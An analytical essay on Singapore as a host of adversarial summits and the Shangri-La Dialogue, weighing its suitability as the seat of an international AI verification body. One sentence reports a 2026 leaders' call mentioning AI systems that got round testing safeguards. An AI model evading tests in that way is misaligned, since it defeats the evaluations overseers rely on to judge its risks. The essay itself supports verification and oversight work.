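# Singapore as host of great-power meetings and international bodies, and its case as a seat for AI verification

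## What a host country provides, and what AI verification would ask of it

A host country is a state that lets foreign governments meet, or an international organisation work, on its territory. It controls the border, the police and the courts, so its guests need promises from it about all three. Austria has made such promises to nuclear inspectors since the 1950s. Governments have begun to discuss agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that might also need inspectors or testers. Singapore, a Southeast Asian city-state that deals closely with both the United States and China, is one place where those inspectors or testers could work. But hosting covers several jobs, and success at one may be weak evidence that a country would succeed at another.

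### Venue, convener, mediator, seat

A country is a venue when it supplies rooms, security and entry but takes no part in the talks. Switzerland was the venue for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The UN ran the meeting, and its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the present spread of AI an experiment on society without a plan in his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

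The convener invites the participants and sets the agenda. Sometimes the host country is also the convener. The United Kingdom both convened the 2023 summit on AI safety and hosted it at Bletchley Park, according to Global Issues' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). A small state can gain considerable convening power by sharing the role. Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in November 2026 with Guterres as co-host, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

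A mediator is a third party that proposes terms or carries them between the sides. Algeria did this in 1980 and 1981, when Iran held American diplomats hostage and would not negotiate directly with the United States. Algerian officials carried proposals between the two governments until they reached a settlement. Mediation requires diplomatic skill and the confidence of both sides, but very little physical space.

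A seat is the city where an international body has its permanent offices or laboratories, under a legal agreement with the host country. Vienna is the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The permanent staff who run such a body are its secretariat. A meeting needs a venue for only a few days, and the parties can go elsewhere next time if it goes badly, but a seat has to work for decades, including the years when the host is on bad terms with one of the members.

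### The host-country agreement

A host-country agreement is the treaty or contract that fixes a body's legal status, premises, immunities and entry rights. Much of it concerns privileges and immunities, the legal protections that keep the body's premises, records and staff out of reach of the host's police and courts. Austria's agreements with two verification bodies are useful examples. The older, signed in December 1957, appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The other, the CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* and Austria, covers the body that runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions.

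Austrian officials may enter the IAEA's headquarters on duty only with the consent of its Director General, and on the Director General's conditions. The CTBTO's version lets them presume consent in a fire or a life-threatening emergency, but they must still leave when asked. The archives of both bodies are inviolable wherever they are, so a file in transit has the same protection as one in the building. Official communications are immune from interception, and the CTBTO has an explicit right to encrypt them. Austrian law does apply inside both buildings, with an important exception: each body can make regulations for its own work, and these override any Austrian law that conflicts with them. If Austria objects, the regulation stands until the dispute is settled. (The bodies accept duties too. Neither may let its building become a refuge for people avoiding arrest.)

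Most IAEA officials are immune only for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, which is narrower than the popular idea of diplomatic immunity. This protection continues after they leave the job. The agency must waive it when immunity would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the agency's interests. Senior officials have roughly the same immunity as diplomats of similar rank.

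Entry matters at least as much, because a body can't do its work if its members can't reach it. Austria promised free and prompt visas to delegates of the IAEA's member states, to its staff and to people on its missions, and it may not refuse any of them entry because of their official work. It can expel them only for abusing their right of residence, with the foreign minister's approval, and after consulting either the delegate's government or the Director General. These rules apply whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the state concerned. An AI verification body would rely heavily on similar rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a verification authority that is a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. If these included the United States and China, their nationals would have to be able to come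 and go freely even when their government was in a dispute with the host.

Both bodies are exempt from taxes and customs duties, and their officials pay no Austrian tax on their salaries. The CTBTO may also buy equipment from any source, move it in and out of Austria without restriction, and operate laboratories. The IAEA has a separate agreement with Austria for its laboratories at Seibersdorf. For an AI body, the equipment would include advanced chips and servers. The Austrian model does not fully cover these, because a host can waive only its own rules, not an export licence requirement if the country that makes the chips imposes one.

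Austria pays for most of the CTBTO's building. It charges the CTBTO a token rent of one Austrian schilling a year, paid to fit out the premises to the organisation's space, technical and security requirements, and supplies extra conference rooms free. The CTBTO pays for routine upkeep. Hosting international organisations in turn brings Austria 19,000 jobs and €1.35 billion of added value a year, according to Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement*, a collection of Austrian news items.

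Host agreements can also protect the host. Under the IAEA agreement, Austria does not become internationally responsible for the agency's acts merely because the agency is based in Vienna. If Austria wants security precautions that affect the agreement, it and the agency must agree on them. A government asked to accept a laboratory that holds a dangerous AI model would presumably want stronger protections, but the verification body's members might want weaker ones, so the clause could be hard to negotiate.

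*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. A host-country agreement mainly concerns the institution. Austria's agreement with the IAEA, for example, keeps Austrian police out of the agency's files, but it does not bind other countries' spies or give the agency a right to inspect anyone. That right has to come from the states that agree to inspection.

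### Verification and testing

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping its commitments, usually by looking for violations. It is difficult because the checks are assumed to face a party that is trying to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. They assume that anyone trying to defeat the checks has a state's resources. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume that one party is actively hiding data centres or training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They want reliable warning before that party has gained a meaningful lead.

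Testing means measuring what an AI model can do or how it behaves, whether or not any treaty requires it. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that developers grant access voluntarily, and that testers find the access inconsistent and get days for the work instead of weeks.

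A voluntary test can still be very useful. For example, if testers find that a model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid, the company has good reasons to want to know. But the company chooses which model to submit, when to submit it, and how much the testers may see, and it can decline the next test. This control matters little while the company cooperates in good faith, but much more if a government that gains by cheating is being tested.

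Scher and Thiergart identify problems that arise when one state tests another's model. The inspectors have to know that they have the right model, and not a less dangerous one prepared for the inspection. The process has to be secure for both sides, since the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are worth stealing and the inspectors' own methods may be sensitive. The tests also have to measure what they are meant to measure, and the science of evaluation is often not good enough to guarantee this. Testing cannot address models that the state never declared, so proposals for verification focus heavily on chips and data centres, which are harder to hide than software.

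An agreement also has to contain something an inspector can check. An inspector might be able to check a rule such as "no training run above a stated size at this site", but not a promise to "develop AI responsibly". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how to turn goals into concrete claims that can be checked. It finds that the mechanisms for checking these claims vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

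Much of the verification work would happen away from the seat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as the method with the strongest precedent, and inspectors have to do that at the data centres. Wasil and colleagues put such visits among the methods that need permission from the state under suspicion, so a host could not grant access to them. The host could offer a base for the inspectors, a safe place for their records, laboratories, and possibly a data centre that both rivals trust, where inspectors could rerun a sample of declared computations without leaking them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a shared centre of roughly this kind in one of its schemes. The centre could be in a third country, but it would not have to be. Scher and Thiergart consider mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" wherever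 it is.

### Why the question is open now

Proposals for AI agreements now include verification, but no international body exists to do it. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The text of their call, published by the President of the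 Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, which they wrote that the world lacks today (letter quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

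Experts disagree about whether the United States and China should attempt AI verification. Some cited by Fortune (2026) suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and constraints on both sides, and the American think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the dialogue should stay a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal. If the two governments take their advice, they will need only an occasional venue, because a seat is necessary only if somebody has to do continuing work there.

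### Five questions to ask of any hosting record

Hosting jobs differ so much that a country's record as a host has to be sorted by type of job before it can support a claim about AI verification. Most of this sorting can be done with five questions.

1. Did both rivals accept the place? For frontier AI the rivals that matter most are the United States and China. A conference of one side's friends is poor evidence however well it went, and agreeing to spend a day somewhere commits a government to far less than stationing staff there.

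2. Did the arrangement last? Even a body with a formal seat can leave. Vindobona reports that KAICIID, a Saudi centre, moved from Vienna to Lisbon and signed a new headquarters agreement with Portugal. Years of operation through bad relations between members should count for more than a signing ceremony.

3. Did it handle secrets? At a summit, the delegations bring their secrets and take them home again. A verification body has to keep other people's: chip inventories, records of training runs, perhaps access to the models themselves. Good police protection at the gate is some evidence of competence, but of a different competence.

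4. Did it have powers over its members? A body may be able to demand information, send inspectors and find a member in breach, or it may only be able to hold discussions. The CTBTO shows how far this can come apart from having a seat. It has offices, staff, sensors and full legal protection in Vienna, yet it cannot carry out the on-site inspections in its treaty because the treaty has never entered into force. For AI the matter is wide open. Wasil and colleagues left the institution's powers, its way of making decisions and its response to violations to future work.

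5. Did the host stay out of the substance? A venue does this almost by definition. It is harder for a country that is also a member of the body it houses, as Austria is of the IAEA, because it then has positions of its own on the body's business. Membership need not disqualify a host. But if inspectors accuse one of the host's major partners of cheating, the host must go on issuing visas and keeping its police out of the building, whatever it thinks of the finding.

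## Single meetings between adversaries: Ma–Xi in 2015 and Trump–Kim in 2018

The two best-known meetings between adversaries in Singapore each took less than a day, and Singapore provided the venue but did not convene them. On 7 November 2015, Xi Jinping of China and Ma Ying-jeou of Taiwan talked for an hour at the Shangri-La Hotel. No leaders of the two sides had met since the Chinese civil war divided them in 1949. On 12 June 2018, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met at a resort on the island of Sentosa for the first summit between a sitting US president and a North Korean leader.

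### The Wang–Koo talks of 1993

An earlier meeting in Singapore strongly influenced the choice of venue in 2015. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and neither government recognises the other, so for decades they had no official contact. By the early 1990s, though, Taiwanese investment on the mainland had reached $7 billion or $8 billion, and each government set up a semi-official body to deal with the resulting practical problems by talking to the other's. The heads of these bodies, Wang Daohan from the mainland and Koo Chen-fu from Taiwan, met in Singapore from 27 to 29 April 1993.

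Wang and Koo met in a conference room on the 26th floor of a shipping company's offices. Cheyne Chiu, secretary-general of Taiwan's body, said at the time that his side wanted "a neutral third country" for the first high-level meeting because it would be awkward for either delegation to go to the other's territory. He said the choice of Singapore was unanimous (Goh, 2015, *China and Taiwan to hold historic summit in Singapore*). Wang and Koo took separate lifts and timed their journeys to arrive together, so that neither would appear to be waiting for the other (USC Center on Public Diplomacy, *China's Xi and Taiwan's Ma balance delicate diplomacy in Singapore talks*).

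The talks became political anyway. Wang used his opening remarks to call for direct transport and trade links, and Taiwan's spokesman complained that this was outside the agreed agenda. Taiwan's main opposition party, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), sent twelve uninvited observers to Singapore, where their leader denounced the talks at a press conference. The Los Angeles Times' *China, Taiwan Talks Seen as Step Toward Reunification* (1993) reports both episodes. The delegations still signed four agreements, in a ceremony that took 20 minutes according to the National Archives of Singapore (1993). The agreements were modest, covering matters such as notarised papers, lost registered mail and a schedule for further contacts.

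Wang and Koo next met in Shanghai in 1998. The talks stalled in 1999, after Taiwan's president described the relationship as one between states, and relations did not warm again until 2008. Singapore could do nothing about the breakdown, and it was not needed for the recovery, since by then the two sides were willing to visit each other. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, had helped to arrange the 1993 talks. Du recalls in *A trusted friend to both Beijing and Taipei* that Lee conceded in his later years that regular direct contact would make Singapore's role irrelevant.

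### How the parties settled on Singapore

Ma had hoped to meet Xi at a summit of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies whose leaders gather once a year. Beijing refused a meeting at the 2014 summit, which it was hosting. In October 2015, during a night tour of the Pearl River in Guangzhou, the head of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, Zhang Zhijun, proposed to his Taiwanese counterpart, Andrew Hsia, that their leaders meet. Hsia suggested Manila, where APEC's leaders would gather the following month, but Zhang said no. Hsia then remembered the 1993 talks and suggested Singapore, and Zhang said they could consider it.

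Beijing's official proposed the meeting, and Taipei's official proposed holding it in Singapore, which was Taipei's second choice. Both sides then asked Singapore to help facilitate the meeting, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015). *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries* said that Singapore, as a friend of both, was happy to "be the venue for their direct dialogue".

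According to Hsia, Beijing refused Manila because a meeting at an international summit could imply that Taiwan was a separate state (the South China Morning Post's *Manila was Taiwan’s first choice as venue for historic presidential summit*). Goh adds that China's chilly relations with the Philippines over the South China Sea were probably another reason. If Goh is right, a host's quarrel with one of the parties was enough to make its capital unacceptable even for one short meeting.

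Singapore's one-China policy helped with the problem of Taiwan's status. Singapore has diplomatic relations with Beijing but not Taipei, and does not treat Taiwan as a separate state, so Ma could visit without his host seeming to receive a foreign head of state. The foreign ministry restated the policy when it confirmed the meeting. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong also restated it after having tea with Ma that evening, and stressed that his remarks were personal (the South China Morning Post's *Tea and pastries after making history*).

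But the policy can't be the whole explanation, because nearly every country in East Asia has one. Du makes this point, and also credits Singapore's long friendship with both sides and its leaders' knowledge of the dispute. That friendship had limits. *Singapore Venue of Choice* (2015), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, recounts that Lee Kuan Yew publicly appealed for calm when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1996, and China's vice-premier told him that it was an internal matter for the Chinese. In 2004, Lee Hsien Loong angered Beijing by visiting Taiwan. China seems to have valued Singapore as a place to meet but had little interest in its opinions.

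Singapore had been a suitable venue for years before Beijing agreed to use it. In March 2014 an RSIS analyst, Li Mingjiang, thought a Ma–Xi meeting was too sensitive to hold anywhere except China or Taiwan (RSIS's *Singapore Happy to Host Ma, Xi* (2014)). The two leaders met in Singapore twenty months later because Beijing had changed its position. Corcuff (2016), in *Beijing to Taipei, via Singapore*, argues that Chinese leaders expected Ma's party, the Kuomintang, to lose the elections of January 2016 to the DPP, and took a gamble on a summit they had long avoided. This included accepting a foreign venue, which many observers considered China's largest concession on sovereignty to Taiwan since the civil war, according to The Diplomat (2018).

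The Trump–Kim summit had more candidate venues. NPR (2018) lists the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, Geneva and Stockholm. China wanted to host the summit, and both Koreas reportedly preferred the demilitarised zone, where Kim had met South Korea's president that April. Trump also liked the zone because it would make good television, until advisers persuaded him not to be seen visiting Kim on Kim's turf. This account comes from a blog post by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, which also says Ulaanbaatar was not chosen because it was too far from the world's media.

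It is less clear who first suggested Singapore in 2018 than in 2015. A South Korean newspaper reported in April 2018 that Singapore was Washington's top choice and that the final negotiations were between Singapore and Mongolia. Its source said that Switzerland and Sweden had dropped out because a North Korean aircraft would struggle to reach them without stopping (RSIS's *US Prefers Singapore as Venue for Trump-Kim Summit* (2018)). The aircraft's range may not have been decisive, since Kim eventually flew to Singapore on a plane borrowed from China that could have taken him to Europe. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in Washington a week before the summit that "we did not put our hand up but we were asked" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan’s Media Doorstop* (2018)).

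The White House gave security and neutrality as its reasons for choosing Singapore. Analysts in Singapore added that the country had no "historical or political baggage" in the Korean dispute and had ties with both sides (RSIS's *Singapore Chosen for Neutrality, Security, Says US* (2018)). North Korea and the United States both had embassies there, so Kim's officials had a base in the city and people who knew it. Singapore's relations with Pyongyang went back more than forty years, and North Koreans could visit without a visa until shortly before the summit. NPR also mentions Singapore's tight control of demonstrations and its ability to pay. The South China Morning Post's *Why Singapore for the Donald Trump-Kim Jong-un summit?* (2018) lists China's approval among the reasons, which suggests that countries outside the talks may also be able to block a venue.

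Singapore could host without being equally close to both sides. It had extensive security ties with the United States and nothing comparable with North Korea. Kim still accepted it as the venue, presumably because he cared about being safe and correctly treated for three days, and Singapore's friendship with Washington did not put that in doubt.

### Notice, protocol and money

The public had four days' notice of the Ma–Xi meeting. Ma later said that the two sides reached agreement on 3 November and that the first reports appeared that evening (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *Remarks by President Ma at international news conference*, 2015). Singapore's officials presumably knew somewhat earlier. They were already preparing for Xi's state visit on 6 and 7 November, which marked 25 years of diplomatic relations, so they would have arranged much of the protection he needed.

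The state visit also gave Xi an unrelated reason to be in Singapore. Jeffrey Wasserstrom, a historian of modern China, lists this among the city's practical attractions in The Diplomat's *The Xi-Ma Meeting* (2015). The leaders needed a city in their part of the world that neither of them governed and that could appear on their schedules without revealing the plan. He thinks Xi would also have wanted police who would reliably prevent rowdy demonstrations, and journalists used to orderly press conferences. These are advantages for a summit, but some of them come from restrictions on protest and the press, which would do little for a verification body and might make outsiders more suspicious of its findings.

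Most of the diplomatic work went into letting Ma and Xi meet as equals without either government recognising the other. They could not meet as presidents. They could not easily meet as party leaders either, as a previous pair had done in 2005, because Ma had given up the chairmanship of the Kuomintang and Taiwanese voters would have objected to their elected president appearing only as a party representative. DeLisle (2016) explains in *Mr. Xi Meets Mr. Ma for a Singapore Fling* that they avoided these problems by calling each other "Mr" and meeting as the "leader of Taiwan" and the "leader of mainland China".

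The staging followed the same logic. They met in a hotel rather than a government building, where one of them might have looked like an official guest. Ma and Xi came into the hotel by different entrances. They then walked into the room from opposite sides at the same moment and pace, and shook hands mid-stage for about 80 seconds in front of more than 600 journalists. Afterwards they had dinner and split the bill. A Taiwanese official, Wu Mei-hung, said beforehand that the dinner was not about who would be whose guest, and that the two sides would also share the rent for the venue (Yin and Lee (2015)).

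After the meeting, each side returned to presenting itself on its own terms. Ma held his press conference behind a name card with Taiwan's flag and the word "president" on it. Xi left his side's press conference to Zhang, who took three questions from friendly media. Singapore had provided a setting where both sides could do this, and it did not have to endorse either.

The preparations for Trump and Kim were bigger and less settled. Trump announced the date and place on 10 May 2018, which gave Singapore just under five weeks. He called the summit off on 24 May, then said on 1 June that it would go ahead on 12 June. Lee Hsien Loong called it "a very major operation" at very short notice when he visited the media centre two days before the meeting (Singapore Prime Minister's Office, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at Doorstop Interview with Local Media*, 2018). Balakrishnan spent five days in June flying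 round the world, first to Washington and then to Pyongyang, and spoke to reporters in Beijing on 9 June (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Edited Transcript of Minister Vivian Balakrishnan's Media Doorstop with Singapore Media*, 2018).

Lee first estimated the cost of the Trump–Kim summit at about S$20 million. The government spent about S$16.3 million (roughly US$12 million), with security the largest expense (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MFA Spokesperson's Comments in Response to Media Queries*, 2018). The estimate had included Kim's hotel room, which annoyed some Singaporeans. One commentator replied that the cost came to a plate of chicken rice per citizen, and marketing experts thought the publicity could be worth more than ten times the cost (Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore says Trump-Kim summit cost just RM48 million, after some question expenses*, 2018).

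In 2015 the two sides split the cost of the room because it mattered that neither was a guest. In 2018 North Korea was short of money, and Singapore could pay for Kim without offending anyone. Singapore accepted both arrangements, and that flexibility is useful in a host. But a summit is a one-off expense that brings worldwide television coverage. An inspectors' laboratory would need funding every year and, if it worked well, would rarely be on television.

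Singapore acted more as a host than as a moderator in 2018, though its officials' descriptions of its role differed. Balakrishnan said in Washington that the summit showed trust in Singapore as an honest and neutral moderator as well as a host (Ghosh, in *June 12 Singapore summit with Kim Jong Un is back on* (2018)). A moderator normally has some hand in the discussion, but Lee told CNN the day before the summit that Singapore had no influence on what the two men discussed or decided: "We are the host, we are the tea and coffee pourers" (Singapore's Prime Minister's Office's *CNN Interview with PM Lee Hsien Loong (Jun 2018)* (2018)).

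### What the leaders agreed, and what came of it

Ma announced two days before meeting Xi that they would sign no agreement and issue no joint statement. Each side would put out its own press release, compatible with the other's (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Ma holds press conference for local and international journalists*, 2015). Both sides kept to this plan, which was partly a response to critics in Taiwan who suspected Ma of preparing a secret deal in his last months in office.

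By then the two sides had signed 23 agreements during Ma's presidency, all through lower-level channels, so their working relationship did not depend on the summit or on Singapore. The summit's value was mostly symbolic, though symbols matter a good deal in this dispute. Ma could tell Taiwanese voters that China's leader had dealt with him as an equal, and both men endorsed the "1992 Consensus", a formula under which there is one China and, in Taipei's version, each side may define for itself what that means.

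The nearest thing to a concrete result was a hotline between Hsia's office and Zhang's, which Ma asked for and Xi said could be dealt with promptly. Ma also raised the missiles China had deployed within reach of Taiwan, and by his account Xi answered that they were in principle not targeted at Taiwan (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *Opening remarks by President Ma at an international press conference*).

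This exchange about missiles was the closest the meeting came to arms control, but it fell far short. An outside observer cannot see where a missile is aimed, and the target can be changed quickly. DeLisle calls Xi's assurance questionable and largely beside the point, partly because China could easily put back even missiles it had removed. A meaningful agreement would have needed a count of the missiles, a list of bases and a way to check both repeatedly. Neither side has disclosed any discussion of such an agreement in Singapore.

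The two governments announced the hotline on 30 December 2015. A week later, China allowed some of its tourists to change planes in Taiwan, which it had previously refused. The DPP won the presidential and legislative elections on 16 January 2016, and within two weeks a Taiwanese newspaper reported that the Chinese side had stopped answering the hotline. Corcuff cites this report as a sign that Beijing had mainly wanted to influence the vote. The hotline was the only mechanism to come out of the meeting, and it apparently worked for less than a month, ending while Ma was still president.

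Trump and Kim signed a joint statement with four main points. The two countries would establish new relations, they would work for a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula, North Korea would work towards the peninsula's complete denuclearisation, and the two would recover the remains of soldiers missing since the Korean War. Trump also promised North Korea unspecified security guarantees. Critics called the text vague and non-binding, according to the Inquirer article *Singapore spent $12 million on US-North Korea summit*.

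The Trump–Kim statement had no verification terms. It lacked a declaration of what North Korea had, a list of places inspectors could visit, and a deadline for each step, which are the minimum inspectors need to check a promise of disarmament. It also did not define denuclearisation, which to Washington meant North Korea's weapons and to Pyongyang also meant the American nuclear threat. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and Kim did not promise to let them back in. Shortly before the summit, the US defence secretary had said he hoped for confidence-building measures with "something verifiable". The statement left any such measures to later negotiations, which the two governments were to hold at the earliest possible date.

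Those negotiations made little progress, and the leaders met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his country's main nuclear complex, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The offer did not cover the country's nuclear sites outside Yongbyon. The Americans said he wanted nearly all the sanctions lifted, but the North Koreans said they had asked for only partial relief. The talks ended early, without a joint statement.

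Vietnam did much the same job as host. Like Singapore, it had diplomatic relations with both countries, firm control of public order and a few weeks to prepare, and no one complained seriously about its hospitality. The Singapore meeting ended with a signed statement and the Hanoi meeting with an abandoned lunch because of what the two leaders were prepared to concede. Vietnam therefore doesn't deserve the blame for Hanoi, and for the same reason Singapore can't claim much of the credit for the statement.

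Trump and Kim met once more in June 2019, in the demilitarised zone. That October their officials held talks near Stockholm, which broke down within a day. Both places had been considered for the 2018 summit before Singapore was chosen, and both proved usable as venues. In 2022 Kim declared that North Korea's status as a nuclear power was irreversible.

### How much two summits can prove

Singapore can run a short, dangerous, heavily publicised meeting. It admitted leaders whom many countries would have found awkward to receive, including one under heavy UN sanctions. It made the arrangements quickly, kept them confidential, and kept the leaders safe. In 2018 it also coped with a cancellation partway through the preparations. If American and Chinese negotiators wanted somewhere to hold a difficult round of AI talks next month, these would be good reasons to consider Singapore.

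The abilities Singapore showed in hosting these meetings carry over only partly to verification. Singapore let Kim in because it wanted the summit to happen, so neither meeting tested whether it would issue a visa it would rather refuse. It kept hotel bookings confidential for a few weeks, whereas verification would require it to guard other governments' secrets for decades.

The two meetings provide no evidence about compliance. Ma and Xi signed nothing, and Trump and Kim signed commitments too vague to verify. Nobody in Singapore was responsible for checking compliance, so Singapore never had to respond to an accusation that one of its guests was cheating.

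The sample is also small. A host that botched one such meeting in five would still get through two without trouble 64% of the time, and through three, counting the Wang–Koo talks, about half the time. The clean record therefore rules out a truly incompetent host, but it can't distinguish a good host from an excellent one.

The sample is also biased toward likely successes, because the parties went to Singapore when they had already decided to meet and expected the place to work. A fairer test would include the occasions when governments considered Singapore but went elsewhere, along with their reasons. The second Trump–Kim summit is an obvious candidate, and there must be others that never became public. Rivals also have offers from other hosts. Within days of the Ma–Xi meeting, Indonesia had volunteered to host or coordinate the next one.

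Singapore's defenders have a good reply, that the selection is itself evidence. China, Taiwan, the United States and North Korea have little in common, and each had a lot to lose from a host that leaked, eavesdropped or favoured the other side, yet all four agreed to Singapore. Governments do not take such decisions casually, and their security services know more about a host than any outside analyst does. Tommy Koh, a veteran Singaporean diplomat, cites the two summits to argue that his country could bring the United States and China together. He says that it is friendly to everyone and a good place for countries in difficulty with each other to meet (Iau, in *Singapore can bring China, US together*).

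It would be odd to dismiss this, though what the four governments trusted Singapore with was a visit of a few days.

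## The Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference run by a London institute

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a better test of Singapore as a venue than a single summit, because it takes place there every year whether or not the United States and China want to talk. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British charity, brings defence ministers, military officers and experts together for a weekend around the start of June, in the hotel where Ma and Xi met in 2015. The conference has met six times since 2019, and the American and Chinese defence chiefs held talks at three of those sessions.

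### How the conference works

About a dozen ministers' deputies and representatives attended the first session in 2002, including an American team led by the deputy defence secretary, according to SG101's *Shangri La Dialogue 2023* (2023), a Singapore government page. By 2024 there were 581 delegates, including 32 ministers and 25 chiefs of armed forces, as well as more than 300 journalists (IISS, 2024). John Chipman, the British strategist who created the conference, chaired 130 plenary sessions over its first twenty editions, according to The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues*, an Australian retrospective.

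Preparation starts in January, when defence officials from the participating countries come to Singapore for a "Sherpa Meeting" that helps shape the agenda. The conference opens on a Friday evening with a speech by a president or prime minister. By custom, the US defence secretary gives the first plenary speech on Saturday morning. When China sends its defence minister, he gives the first one on Sunday morning.

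The plenaries are on the record, and speakers take questions from the floor, including from their rivals' officers. In 2024, a Chinese general suggested to the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, that the Philippines' recent actions had jeopardised regional peace. A journalist then asked Marcos whether China would cross a red line if its water cannon killed a Filipino sailor. Marcos answered that the wilful killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war.

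Many delegations come mainly for the private meetings. The IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and believes that many more took place without its help. The Strategist's *The Shangri-La defence dance* (2019) calls the event speed dating for defence ministers. The IISS's trustees argue in its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024) that officials who want to meet unofficially and out of public view often find it easier to do so under the institute's auspices.

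This is plausible, because a minister who flies to a rival's capital has to explain why he went, and both sides have to agree on what the visit means. At Shangri-La both ministers already have a public reason to attend, so they need only a room and half an hour. If the talk goes badly, they still have a dozen other meetings to report. The conference also helps with smaller disputes. In 2026 Malaysia's defence minister publicly attacked Norway for its handling of a missile sale, and his Norwegian counterpart met him on the sidelines and apologised for cancelling the export licence.

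### Who decides, and who pays

The IISS, which convenes the dialogue, decided not to hold the 2021 session because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It made the decision "in close consultation with the Singapore Government", according to the *Statement on Cancellation of Shangri-La Dialogue 2021* (2021) from MINDEF, Singapore's defence ministry. The ministry supported the decision and said it would look for safer ways to keep up its own contacts.

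As well as hosting the dialogue, Singapore uses the weekend for its own diplomacy. MINDEF's *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) lists what the government planned for the latest session. The defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, would speak at a plenary, chair round tables for visiting ministers on both days and hold bilateral meetings. He would also host a breakfast for the ministers of the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which link Singapore with Malaysia, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The president would hold a reception at the Istana, his official residence. This is a much larger role than the one Lee Hsien Loong described in 2018, when he said Singapore's job was to pour the tea and coffee.

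Singapore and corporate sponsors help fund the Dialogue. The Strategist's 2019 article calls whatever Singapore pays the IISS "a bargain" for a country that gets an annual visit from the US defence secretary. The institute's total income was £32.3 million in the year to September 2024, and multi-year agreements guarantee part of its conference funding. The Dialogue's lead sponsors in 2024 were the arms and aerospace companies Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the military software company Palantir were in the next tier.

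### American and Chinese attendance since 2019

China first sent its defence minister in 2011 and did not do so again until 2019. The table gives the record from then on.

| Year | Head of US delegation | Head of Chinese delegation | Did the defence chiefs hold talks in Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes |
| 2020 and 2021 | No conference | No conference | No conference |
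| 2022 | Lloyd Austin, defence secretary | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes |
| 2023 | Lloyd Austin, defence secretary | Li Shangfu, defence minister | No: China refused |
| 2024 | Lloyd Austin, defence secretary | Dong Jun, defence minister | Yes |
| 2025 | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, National Defense University | No: Dong did not come |
| 2026 | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Major General Meng Xiangqing, National Defense University | No: Dong did not come |

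The most informative year is 2023, when the American and Chinese militaries had an urgent reason to talk and almost no practical obstacle to doing so, but didn't. Austin and Li were in the same hotel for a weekend, and the organisers would have provided a room. Austin had asked for a meeting, but Beijing refused and objected to the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. The two men shook hands at the opening dinner and had no substantive conversation. That same weekend, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, about 150 yards away.

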